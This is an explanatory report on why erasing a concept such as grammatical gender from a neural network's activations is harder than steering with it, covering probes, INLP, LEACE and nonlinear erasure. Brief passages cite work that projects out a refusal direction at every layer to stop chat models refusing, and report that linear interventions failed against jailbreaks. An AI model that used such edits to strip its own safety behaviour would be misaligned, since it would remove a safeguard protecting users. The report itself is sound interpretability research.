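# Why erasing a concept from a neural network is harder than steering its outputs

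## What it means to erase a concept and to steer with it

Concept erasure and activation steering both edit the internal state of a neural network. Erasure aims to remove a concept, such as the gender of a noun, from that state. Steering aims to change the network's output by pushing its state towards or away from the concept. People who work with both often find steering easier. Adding one vector can be enough to change the output, while removing a direction often leaves the concept readable, usable or easy to restore. How much of this difference is real depends on what the two terms mean, and researchers have not used them consistently.

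### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activation is a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

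Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged axes. If we rotated the whole space and rotated the weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So it is more natural to look for a concept as a direction, meaning a unit vector that usually mixes many of the numbers, than to look for it in a single number.

Grammatical gender is a convenient example. In French, *table* is feminine and *livre* (book) is masculine, and the article must agree with the noun, as in *la table* and *le livre*. The article is also the first word to show the gender. In the translations that *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) examined, article and noun agreed 97 to 100% of the time, so the probability of *le* relative to *la* is a fair measure of the gender a model is about to express.

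To find grammatical gender inside a model, researchers collect activations for many nouns whose gender they know and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues trained such probes for gender, number, tense and other properties on the middle layer of two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. One of these directions was among the strongest influences on the gender probe in all 15 languages in their data that mark grammatical gender.

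A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the masculine nouns from that of the feminine nouns, which gives a direction called the difference in means. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) compares this direction with those taken from two kinds of trained classifier, using about 6,000 inanimate nouns each in Spanish and French. Removing the difference in means closed 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, compared with 77% and 44% for the classifiers' directions. However, the score measures the gap along only one chosen direction, so it does not test whether a newly trained probe could still sort the nouns by gender.

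All of this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form is hard to refute because any failure can count as an exception. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify a model, a place in it, a concept and a dataset for each claim. They also distinguish two claims that people often confuse: that a linear probe can read the concept from the activation, and that the model's later computation uses what the probe reads.

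### The two operations

Write h for an activation, v for a steering vector, u for a unit vector and α for a number that sets the strength. Additive steering replaces h with

h + αv

and projection, also called directional ablation, replaces it with

h − (h·u)u

where h·u is the dot product, the amount of h that lies along u. After projection that amount is exactly zero.

In an invented example, the activation for *table* is h = (2, 1, 3) and the gender direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with feminine as the positive side. Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so *table* is two units to the feminine side. Steering it towards masculine with v = u and α = −4 gives (2 − 2.4, 1 − 3.2, 3) = (−0.4, −2.2, 3), which is two units to the masculine side. Projecting gender out means subtracting 2u, which gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6, 3) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose dot product with u is zero.

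In the same example, *livre* has the activation (−0.4, −2.2, 1), which lies at −2 along u and has a lower third number than *table*. Projection turns it into (0.8, −0.6, 1). The two nouns now match in their first two numbers, but a probe can still use the third to tell them apart. Suppose a later layer picks the article by adding the amount along u to the third number and subtracting 2, and writes *la* when the result is positive. Before the edit, *table* scores 3. After projection it scores 1, so the model still writes *la*. After steering it scores −1, so the model writes *le*.

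In this example the third number is a second carrier of gender. A carrier is any direction, position, layer or component that holds a usable copy of the concept. Steering only had to outweigh the second carrier, which it left unchanged. Projection failed because it removed only one of the two carriers, and this was partly due to the choice of u. If u had been the difference in means of the two nouns, which includes the third number, projection would have made their activations identical. Real models have thousands of dimensions and dozens of layers, and it is seldom obvious in advance whether a failed removal comes from a badly chosen direction or from copies that no single direction covers.

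### Three meanings of "erased"

**A probe can no longer decode the concept.** *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defined this formally. A set of activations is guarded for a concept, with respect to a class of classifiers, if no classifier in the class predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common label. If the class is all linear classifiers, the activations are linearly guarded. The paper also introduced INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. The later LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) looks for the smallest edit that linearly guards the activations. Whether a concept counts as erased depends heavily on the class of classifiers. On word vectors sorted by their association with men or women, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49%, but a small nonlinear network trained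 on the same edited vectors still reached 85%.

Erasing a concept can mean that the model no longer uses it. A model may leave a concept unused even when the concept can be decoded from its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it then predicted words. Removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 90%. Where a phrase begins was also easy to decode, at 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, but removing it barely changed word prediction, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. If so, the concept is unused only in the layer they edited.

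**Further training cannot recover the concept.** This standard of erasure matters most where someone may have access to the weights. Any capable network can learn French gender from enough French, so the erased network should be compared with one that never had the concept. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. Unlearning, which changes a model's weights to remove a piece of knowledge, often fails to meet this standard. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports methods that reduced accuracy on the forgotten data to 0% but left the ability fully restorable. In the networks studied in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), erased concepts came back even when the further training used unrelated material.

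A concept can be absent by one of these standards and present by another. Phrase boundaries could be decoded from a layer of BERT, but the model did not use them at that layer. A concept that no linear probe can find may still affect the output nonlinearly. Someone who reports that a concept is "gone" has usually tested only one of the three standards.

Steering only has to change a model's output. Brinkmann and colleagues set a single direction to an unusually high or low value while a model translated, and counted how often the translation came out with the other gender, number or tense. Changing one direction was often enough for many concepts but not for some, and extreme settings sometimes produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. A careful steering test also limits such damage, but it doesn't require the original gender to be absent from the model's activations.

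### Sufficiency and necessity

At a given place in a given model, a direction is sufficient for a concept if adding it makes the output express the concept, and necessary if removing it stops the output from expressing the concept. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) likewise tests sufficiency by adding a direction and necessity by projecting it out.

A direction can be only partly necessary for a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested both sufficiency and necessity on a behaviour it labels derailing. Adding the fitted direction produced the behaviour. Projecting it out reduced derailments from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one run and from 23 to 5 in another, while projecting out a random direction left them at 19 and 23. The fitted direction therefore accounts for most of the derailments, and something else accounts for the rest.

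Successful steering is weak evidence about what the model does without steering. The LessWrong post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* points out that a direction that merely correlates with the right one can move an activation across a decision boundary if the push is large enough. Several directions can also each be enough to produce the same output. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built one kind of steering vector for risk-taking from task instructions and another from the model's own past choices. Both kinds changed how four models played gambling games. Removing from each kind whatever it shared with the other left 92% of its effect intact.

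That result concerns the vectors, but when Kocielnik and colleagues projected other sets of steering directions out of the model's activations at every layer, the vectors kept only 61% and 40% of their effect on play. Directions that are separate where they enter the network may therefore still depend on the same later computations.

A direction is sufficient for steering if an edit to it can reach the output by one route, but it is necessary only if every other route is missing or too weak to matter. A direction can easily be sufficient without being necessary, and this is the simplest reason to expect erasing a concept to be harder than steering with it.

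### Three contrasts in one comparison

This report examines the claim that erasing a concept from a network is harder than steering the same network with the same concept. Most of the evidence compares an experiment in which adding a vector changed the output with another in which projecting out a direction failed to remove the concept. Such a comparison varies three things at once.

Suppressing a behaviour is often easier than inducing one, though the evidence is mixed. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), intervening on a random set of internal features removed the model's original answer in 74 to 88% of cases in most subject areas, but almost never produced the intended new answer. *Gradient Atoms* (2026), which extracts steering vectors from training gradients, found a similar pattern. All five vectors tested could suppress their behaviour almost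 completely, but only two could strengthen it much. By contrast, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) got better results from boosting helpful units than from damping unhelpful ones, though the advantage was large on only one of its three reasoning tests (82.8% against 71.6%). If erasing a concept only meant stopping the model from giving an answer, erasure would often be easier than steering.

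Adding a fixed vector and projecting are different operations, even when both are used to suppress a concept. Adding the concept's vector with a negative sign moves every activation by the same amount, which the experimenter sets. Projection removes whatever component each activation already has along u, leaving that component at zero. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes applying addition at one well-chosen layer and projection at all layers.

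The directions often differ too. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers commonly compute a steering vector for each layer and position and keep the one with the strongest or clearest effect on behaviour. Erasure methods instead choose directions that help a probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two criteria for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probing directions were. *Centered Ablation* (2026) likewise found that, of the directions it tested for removal, the one that best separated the classes was the least effective to project out. Some erasures may therefore fail more because of the direction chosen than because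 the concept is hard to erase.

The last distinction is between changing a model's outputs and removing information from it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that the two depend on different parts of the model. The final stage, which turns activations into words, can become insensitive to a fact and so keep it out of the text, while the earlier layers still encode the fact as before.

By the standard of information, steering does not erase gender, even though it makes the article wrong. Adding −4u to the activations of both *table* and *livre* gives (−0.4, −2.2, 3) and (−2.8, −5.4, 1). Because every activation moves by the same vector, the differences between them are unchanged. A probe trained on the steered activations would therefore predict gender just as well as one trained on the originals.

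## What is proved about linear erasure

An edit that defeats probes has to move the classes relative to each other, which steering does not have to do. All linear probes fail if and only if the classes have the same mean activation. The proof came in 2023, three years after INLP, and it helps explain why INLP removes more than it needs to.

### Removing one probe at a time

INLP projects out the direction of a probe's weights, after which that probe gives every activation the same score. A new probe trained on the edited activations can often find another direction that still predicts the concept, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the step until a new probe does no better than guessing. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so with two classes, n rounds remove n dimensions and together amount to a single projection.

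A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose feminine and masculine nouns are equally common and their activations (x₁, x₂) follow normal distributions, with mean (1, 0) for feminine nouns and (−1, 0) for masculine ones. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. The classes differ only in the mean of x₁, so x₂ has the same distribution in both.

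A probe that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time, while the best linear probe, with direction (1, −0.8), is right 95% of the time. The best probe gives weight to x₂, which carries no information about gender by itself, because x₂ helps predict the noise in x₁. Subtracting 0.8·x₂ from x₁ cuts the variance within each class from 1 to 0.36 without changing the gap between the class means.

INLP projects out (1, −0.8), which leaves only the perpendicular direction (0.8, 1). The classes still differ along this direction because x₁ contributes to it, and a new probe reaches 68% accuracy. A second round removes this direction too, so every activation becomes (0, 0). INLP takes two rounds to remove a class difference that lies along one axis, and it also destroys x₂.

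### Choosing a direction to remove

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduces R-LACE, a method that searches directly for the best direction to remove. It treats erasure as a game between a projection, which removes a fixed number of dimensions and is chosen to maximize prediction error, and a probe, which is trained to minimize that error.

When the probe is a linear regression with squared error, the game's exact solution is to project out the covariance between activations and labels. INLP's first regression instead finds this covariance multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which turned (1, 0) into (1, −0.8) in the example. INLP therefore does not, in general, find the smallest set of directions to remove. In the example, removing (1, 0) leaves only x₂, from which no probe can predict the label with more than 50%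 accuracy.

For ordinary classifiers there is no such formula. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes it difficult to search over projections alone. R-LACE therefore includes these averages in the search, alternating small gradient steps for the probe and the projection. In every experiment on gender, it found a single dimension whose removal was enough.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used geometric reasoning to develop a simpler method than INLP. INLP often trains a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest gap between the classes. Its direction depends almost entirely on the activations near the edges of the classes. Their method, mean projection, computes the difference in means, which depends on every activation, and projects it out once.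 With more than two classes, it takes one projection fewer than there are classes.

### Why equal means are the exact condition

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved the missing theorem in *LEACE*. They define linear guardedness by loss instead of accuracy. A concept is linearly guarded if no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of any scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Log loss, the usual choice for training probes, and squared error are both convex.

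Suppose the class means are equal. A linear probe gives activation h the score w·h + b, so its average score over a class is the score of that class's mean, which is the same number for every class. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss in each class is at least the loss from giving every member that number. The probe therefore does no better than giving every activation the same score.

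Conversely, linear guardedness requires zero covariance between the activation h and the label z. Let z be 1 for feminine nouns and 0 for masculine ones, and let p be the proportion of feminine nouns. The best constant guess assigns every noun the probability p. At that guess, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the probe's weights is the average of (p − z)h, which equals −Cov(h, z). If the covariance is not zero, moving the weights a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so a linear probe beats the constant guess, which linear guardedness rules out.

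It remains to connect the covariance to the means. Writing μ₁ and μ₀ for the two class means, a short calculation gives

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

so the covariance is the difference in means times a positive number, and one is zero exactly when the other is. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that released LEACE, proves this identity for any number of classes. The covariances then form a matrix, the cross-covariance, with one column per class.

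If we replace h by Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector, the covariance with the label becomes P·Cov(h, z). The theorem therefore implies that the edit linearly guards the concept exactly when P maps the difference in means to zero. Mean projection does this, so it linearly guards the concept, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues had not proved.

### LEACE: the smallest sufficient edit

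Many matrices send the difference in means to zero. One of them sends everything to zero. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that moves activations least, in mean squared distance, and found a formula for it:

r(h) = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all activations, W is the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, computed over all classes together, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the direction of W times the difference between the class means. If the activations do not vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

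One activation in the example is (2, 1). The pooled mean is zero. The gap between the classes adds 1 to the variance of x₁, so the pooled covariance is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

1. **Whiten.** Multiplying by W stretches and squeezes the space until every direction has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The activation becomes (1.31, 0.58).
2. **Project.** The part of it that lies along the whitened difference in means is (0.97, −0.36).
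3. **Unwhiten.** Multiplying that part by W⁻¹ returns it to the original space, where it is (1.2, 0).

Subtracting this from (2, 1) gives (0.8, 1). In general, LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8·x₂, x₂). Mean projection sets x₁ to zero, whereas LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess of x₁ from x₂. This guess has the same distribution in both classes because x₂ does. The edited activation also stays closer to the original than with mean projection.

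| Edit | Best linear probe afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 68% | 0.83 |
| INLP, two rounds | 50% | 3 |
| Mean projection | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | 50% | 1.36 |

For two classes, the LEACE formula simplifies enough to compare easily with the other methods. INLP removes an activation's component along the probe's direction, and mean projection removes its component along the difference in means. LEACE uses the direction of the best least-squares probe to determine how much to subtract, but subtracts along the difference in means. This makes it an oblique projection, meaning the change to an activation need not be perpendicular to the space containing the edited activations.

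If activations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, whitening changes nothing and LEACE is the same as mean projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under the same assumptions, deleting a concept with a steering vector is also LEACE. Everything LEACE adds to mean projection is there to handle correlations. The resulting oblique projection can make an activation longer, for example by mapping (0, 3) to (2.4, 3). In some models, Belrose and colleagues saw activations grow without limit at certain layers and had to blend in an orthogonal projection to stop it.

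A larger change can be more useful than the smallest one. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) still requires P to send the difference in means to zero, but uses the remaining freedom in choosing P to preserve the covariance between activations and the labels of another task.

If the editor knows the label of every activation, an even smaller edit is possible, and it closely resembles steering. For two equally common classes, EleutherAI's post shows that the optimal edit adds half the difference in means to one class and subtracts it from the other. In the example, this moves every activation by exactly 1 unit. But because the edit depends on the label, it can add information about the concept to the activations. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5 for masculine nouns and 0.75 for feminine nouns. Moving each class by 0.125 makes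 the averages equal, but masculine nouns now have the values 0.125 and 1.125, and feminine nouns have −0.125 and 0.875. The two classes no longer share any values, so a nonlinear classifier can identify the gender every time. Similarly, in EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE cannot add information about the concept, because its edit depends only on the activation.

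### How many dimensions does a concept fill?

In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender in word vectors spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". They had run 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors and 300 on BERT activations. If gender filled that many dimensions, that would largely explain why it is hard to remove.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the word-vector experiments and needed only one mean projection to get the result that took INLP 10 to 15 projections. INLP's later rounds seem to have had the same effect as any reduction in dimensions, rather than removing subtle traces of gender. Over 35 rounds, the agreement between the vectors and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489, but one mean projection followed by 34 projections along random directions gave 0.478 on average. The later rounds also disturbed the vectors more.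 Among 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, INLP changed 43 and mean projection changed 8.

R-LACE gave the same result for gender, which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues contrasted with the earlier hypothesis that capturing gender takes many directions. For part of speech, with 18 classes, Belrose and colleagues found that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions of BERT's activations, yet a probe could still predict the class better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most that can be needed to erase the differences between 18 class means.

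So needing many rounds of INLP does not by itself show that a concept occupies many dimensions. In the two-class example, the extra round was needed because of the choice of direction. A probe trained on limited data will also slightly miss its own best direction, which leaves some information about the concept for the next round to remove.

Ravfogel and colleagues were still right that a probe can read gender from many directions. Imagine 100 independent coordinates with variance 1, each averaging 0.2 higher for feminine nouns. Any single coordinate gives 54% accuracy, and all of them together give 84%. The coordinates are redundant, since we could delete half of them and still read gender quite well. But removing a single direction, the difference in means, equalises all 100 averages at once. Redundancy within a layer therefore doesn't prevent linear erasure if we can choose any direction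 to remove, though it is a problem if we remove coordinates, or badly chosen directions, one at a time.

### Differences that the means do not show

Suppose masculine nouns take the values −1 and +1 equally often along some direction, and feminine nouns take −3 and +3 equally often. Both means are zero, so the covariance with the label is also zero and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. But a classifier that squares the value can still identify the gender, because the result is 1 for every masculine noun and 9 for every feminine one.

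Real activations have differences of this kind. *MANCE* (2026) adds a step after LEACE that removes the two directions in which the classes' spreads differ most, because a nonlinear probe can otherwise recover the concept from them. Even when the spreads match, the classes may still differ in skewness or in some more complicated shape. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) concludes that preventing every classifier from recovering the concept requires the classes' whole distributions to match, and warns that a nonlinear probe may fail only because it was hard to train. The distribution-matching method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) can leave the means slightly apart, so the paper suggests running a version of LEACE first. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier nonlinear erasers offer only limited guarantees.

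Even for linear probes, the theorem covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose 90% of feminine nouns have the value 1 and 10% have −9, while 90% of masculine nouns have −1 and 10% have 9. Both classes have a mean of zero, so a probe trained with log loss learns a weight of zero. A cutoff at zero still classifies 90% of the nouns correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. The AUROC in this example would be 81%.

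Haghighatkhah and colleagues saw that outliers could defeat mean projection in this way and proposed replacing the mean with a Tukey median, a central point that has many activations on either side of any plane through it. This guarantees a minimum number of misclassified activations, but the number is small. It is 25 for the 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions in their experiments. No single projection can guarantee many more in the worst case, and an exact Tukey median is impractical to compute in so many dimensions.

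### A classifier on top

People often erase a concept to train another classifier on the edited activations, for example one that predicts a person's profession without using gender. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether the new classifier's predictions can still reveal the concept. They studied log-linear models, which compute one linear score per label and turn the scores into probabilities. Activations are log-linearly guarded if no such model can predict the concept from them better than it could from the proportions of the concept's labels alone.

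If the concept and the new task both have two values, the predictions cannot leak the concept. A two-way prediction only shows which side of a line the activation falls on, so any prediction that leaked the concept would be a successful linear probe. The proof assumes that we judge probes only by the side of the line, with one fixed level of confidence. Equal means do not guarantee this stricter kind of guardedness. In the example with outliers, a two-way classifier with its cutoff at zero leaks a great deal.

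With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. Suppose feminine nouns form two clusters, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and masculine nouns form two more, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both class means are (0, 0). A classifier with one label per cluster can give each label a weight vector that points towards its cluster. If the weights are large enough, the classifier predicts the right cluster almost every time, and the cluster determines the gender. This works because picking the largest of the four linear scores is a nonlinear operation.

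The final layer of a language model picks among tens of thousands of words in the same way. Earlier work, including amnesic probing, had assumed that this layer could not recover a linearly erased concept because the layer is linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell show that this reasoning is invalid. They prove that a leaking classifier exists for data arranged in such regions, but not that ordinary training finds one.

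### One dataset and one layer

Equal means across a collection of activations do not guarantee equal means within its subsets. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out in the INLP paper that a dataset of biographies may be guarded for gender as a whole while a probe can still recover gender among the nurses. Suppose that along some direction women have mean 1 and men −1 among nurses, and the reverse holds among surgeons. With equal numbers in all four groups, the overall means are the same for women and men, so LEACE changes nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls the usual condition global linear guardedness and proposes a stricter one that must hold within each class of the task. INLP addresses the problem by training each round's probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

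The theorem covers only the data used to fit the eraser. An eraser fitted on encyclopedia articles makes the class means equal on those articles. If the difference in means points in another direction in chat transcripts, a probe trained on the transcripts may still detect the concept.

The guarantee also covers only linear functions of the edited activation, and the next layer of a network is not linear. If a feature is ±1 for one class and ±3 for the other, a layer that computes something like a square turns these values into 1 and 9, and a linear probe on its output can recover the concept. A later layer can also copy the concept from another token position that was not edited. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, refitting it each time because each edit changes the inputs to the following layers.

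### Is nonlinear erasure possible at all?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that a concept cannot be completely erased from a model's activations without losing everything else in them. They study safety, where the aim is to erase harmfulness from a language model without hurting its harmless abilities. They assume that activations have finite variance and carry some information about the concept. They consider every function, linear or not, whose output is statistically independent of the concept, and measure damage by mean squared distance from the original activations. According to their theorem, any such function that is not constant does more damage than replacing every activation with the overall mean.

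The proof wrongly infers that if the output is independent of the concept, it must be constant once we know the concept. The two-class example is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. After mean projection only x₂ varies, and x₂ has the same distribution for both genders, so the output is fully independent of gender. The mean squared change is 2, compared with 3 for replacing every activation with the overall mean and 1.36 for LEACE, which also achieves full independence here. The general result is therefore not established, although the experiments behind it still provide some evidence. Yang and colleagues found that a curved boundary separated harmful from harmless prompts in the models' activations, and that linear interventions failed against many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

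By contrast, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that perfect erasure against any classifier is always possible if the set of possible activations is finite and larger than the number of classes, and no activation is shared between classes. For example, suppose there are four equally likely activations, A and B for feminine nouns and C and D for masculine ones. Mapping A and C to one point and B and D to another removes all information about gender and keeps one of the original two bits. More generally, perfect erasure can keep at most the information that remains in the activation once the gender is known. It can reach this limit if the activations within each class have the same probabilities, in some order. Otherwise, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information.

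This measures usefulness in bits, whereas Yang and colleagues measure damage by distance, and both may matter in a working network. Pairing A with D would have kept as many bits as pairing A with C. But the later layers of a trained network were trained on activations in particular regions, so an arbitrary relabelling could leave them unable to use the information that survives.

The construction also requires knowing the distribution of each class. The map has to treat A and C differently from the start, so applying it requires already being able to tell the genders apart without error. Belrose and colleagues suspect that, in general, erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in encrypted form, which no practical probe could read. They conjecture that, unless we know in detail how the data was generated, no practical edit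 can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier and leave the rest of the activation intact.

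## Why adding a vector is the easier task in theory

Erasing a concept means preventing every probe that anyone might train from recovering it, whereas steering only has to change the behavior of one network, whose weights stay fixed. Adding a vector would often look easier even if we judged both edits only by the model's output, because steering needs just one representation of the concept that affects the output, while erasure has to deal with all of them. The experimenter can also choose the size of the added vector, while projection can remove only the component already present. Both of these advantages exist in some networks but not in others.

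### Three copies of one concept

Suppose a network stores a concept in three numbers, a, b and c, each of which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. An output unit adds them up and fires if the sum exceeds 0.5.

Deleting one copy leaves a sum of 2, and deleting two leaves 1. The unit still fires in both cases, so we have to delete all three copies to silence it. When the concept is absent, adding 1 to a single copy is enough to make the unit fire.

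We can silence the unit without deleting anything. When the concept is present, adding −3 to the carrier a changes it from 1 to −2. The sum is then −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so the unit stays silent. Projecting out a alone would not silence the unit.

If we raise the threshold to 2.5, deleting any one copy stops the unit from firing, while adding 1 to one copy no longer makes it fire. We would have to add 1 to all three copies, or 3 to one of them.

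| Concept | Edit | Sum | Fires above 0.5? | Fires above 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | None | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Delete one copy | 2 | Yes | No |
| Present | Delete two copies | 1 | Yes | No |
| Present | Set a to −2 | 0 | No | No |
| Absent | None | 0 | No | No |
| Absent | Add 1 to one copy | 1 | Yes | No |
| Absent | Add 3 to one copy | 3 | Yes | Yes |

The number of copies is the same at both thresholds, so the difficulty of removal depends on how the network combines the copies, not on redundancy alone.

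Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to describe the two cases in experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another. In an OR circuit, corrupting one of two inputs changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one input in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. In an AND circuit, corrupting either input breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not repair it. A researcher who only removes components will therefore find every part of an AND circuit but may miss an OR circuit. Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination is very common in neural networks, citing evidence that people can prune large networks without much loss in performance.

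In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for AND and OR gates in GPT-2 small, an early language model, along with a third kind, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share. An ADDER has no asymmetry, since adding one copy and deleting one copy change the output by the same amount. Their main test task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Cutting one connection into an OR gate barely changed the model's predictions, whereas cutting one connection into an AND gate did about as much damage as cutting two. Part of this is true by definition, because they counted a connection as OR only if a search based on removal had missed it. They also found that OR gates almost always received connections from components with the same function, while AND gates combined different functions. This finding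 is more informative, and it fits the idea of spare copies.

We don't know how common each kind of connection is. One search method found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while another found far more ADDERs. ADDERs also contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds. If most carriers of a concept worked like ADDERs, we would expect removing some of them to have a partial effect, and the one-carrier argument would matter less than the OR example suggests.

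### Routes through the network

Removal has to cut every route from the noun to the article, but it can cut each route at any point, so it doesn't have to delete every copy of gender. If layer 5 writes a copy that layer 10 turns into a second copy, and only the second directly affects the article, deleting the second is enough.

In a transformer, later layers get all their information about the input from the residual stream, so an edit to every token position at one layer can intercept all of it. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, edit a single layer for this reason. But a concept such as gender may also be encoded along other directions at that layer, and later layers may be able to recompute it. For example, after we project out the gender direction, the activation for the French noun *table* still identifies the word, and a later layer that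 encodes the genders of French nouns can write "feminine" back into the stream.

This is one reason to repeat a projection at every layer, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) do to stop chat models from refusing requests. An added vector stays in the residual stream, so it doesn't need to be added again at every layer.

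*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether a model soon makes its own copies of an added vector. The experiment added a vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping any other changes made by the layers in between. If those layers had made a usable copy, the steering effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the vector was subtracted at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. For most of the network, then, steering depended on a single carrier, the added vector.

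### How hard to push

Suppose the model reads the concept through a linear score, w·h + b. Adding αv changes the score by α(w·v), so if w·v is not zero, we can produce any score by choosing α. Projecting out u changes the score by −(h·u)(w·u), and we cannot adjust the size of that change.

The advantage disappears if the network limits what each carrier can contribute. Suppose the network in the example limits each copy to between 0 and 1 before adding them up. Setting a to −2 now counts as 0, so the output still fires when the threshold is 0.5. Adding 3 to one copy raises its contribution only to 1, which is too little when the threshold is 2.5. Subtraction would then have to change as many copies as deletion does. Real transformers are neither fully linear nor capped this neatly, but they usually rescale activations before using them as a layer's input, so a very strong push shrinks everything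 else in that input.

### The safest direction to add

If we knew w, the most efficient direction to add would be w itself, but we usually do not know it. In a post written before the one on erasure with known labels, EleutherAI worked out which direction is safest to add when w is unknown.

The result assumes that the concept has two values and that the reader is linear and has a lower loss on our dataset's labels than the best constant guess. The loss must be convex and must never rise as the score moves towards the correct label. The model's own concept need not match our labels exactly. If we label sentences as true or false, some labels may be wrong because we share common misconceptions, and the model may represent a slightly different concept. Its reader would probably still have a lower loss on our labels than the best constant guess.

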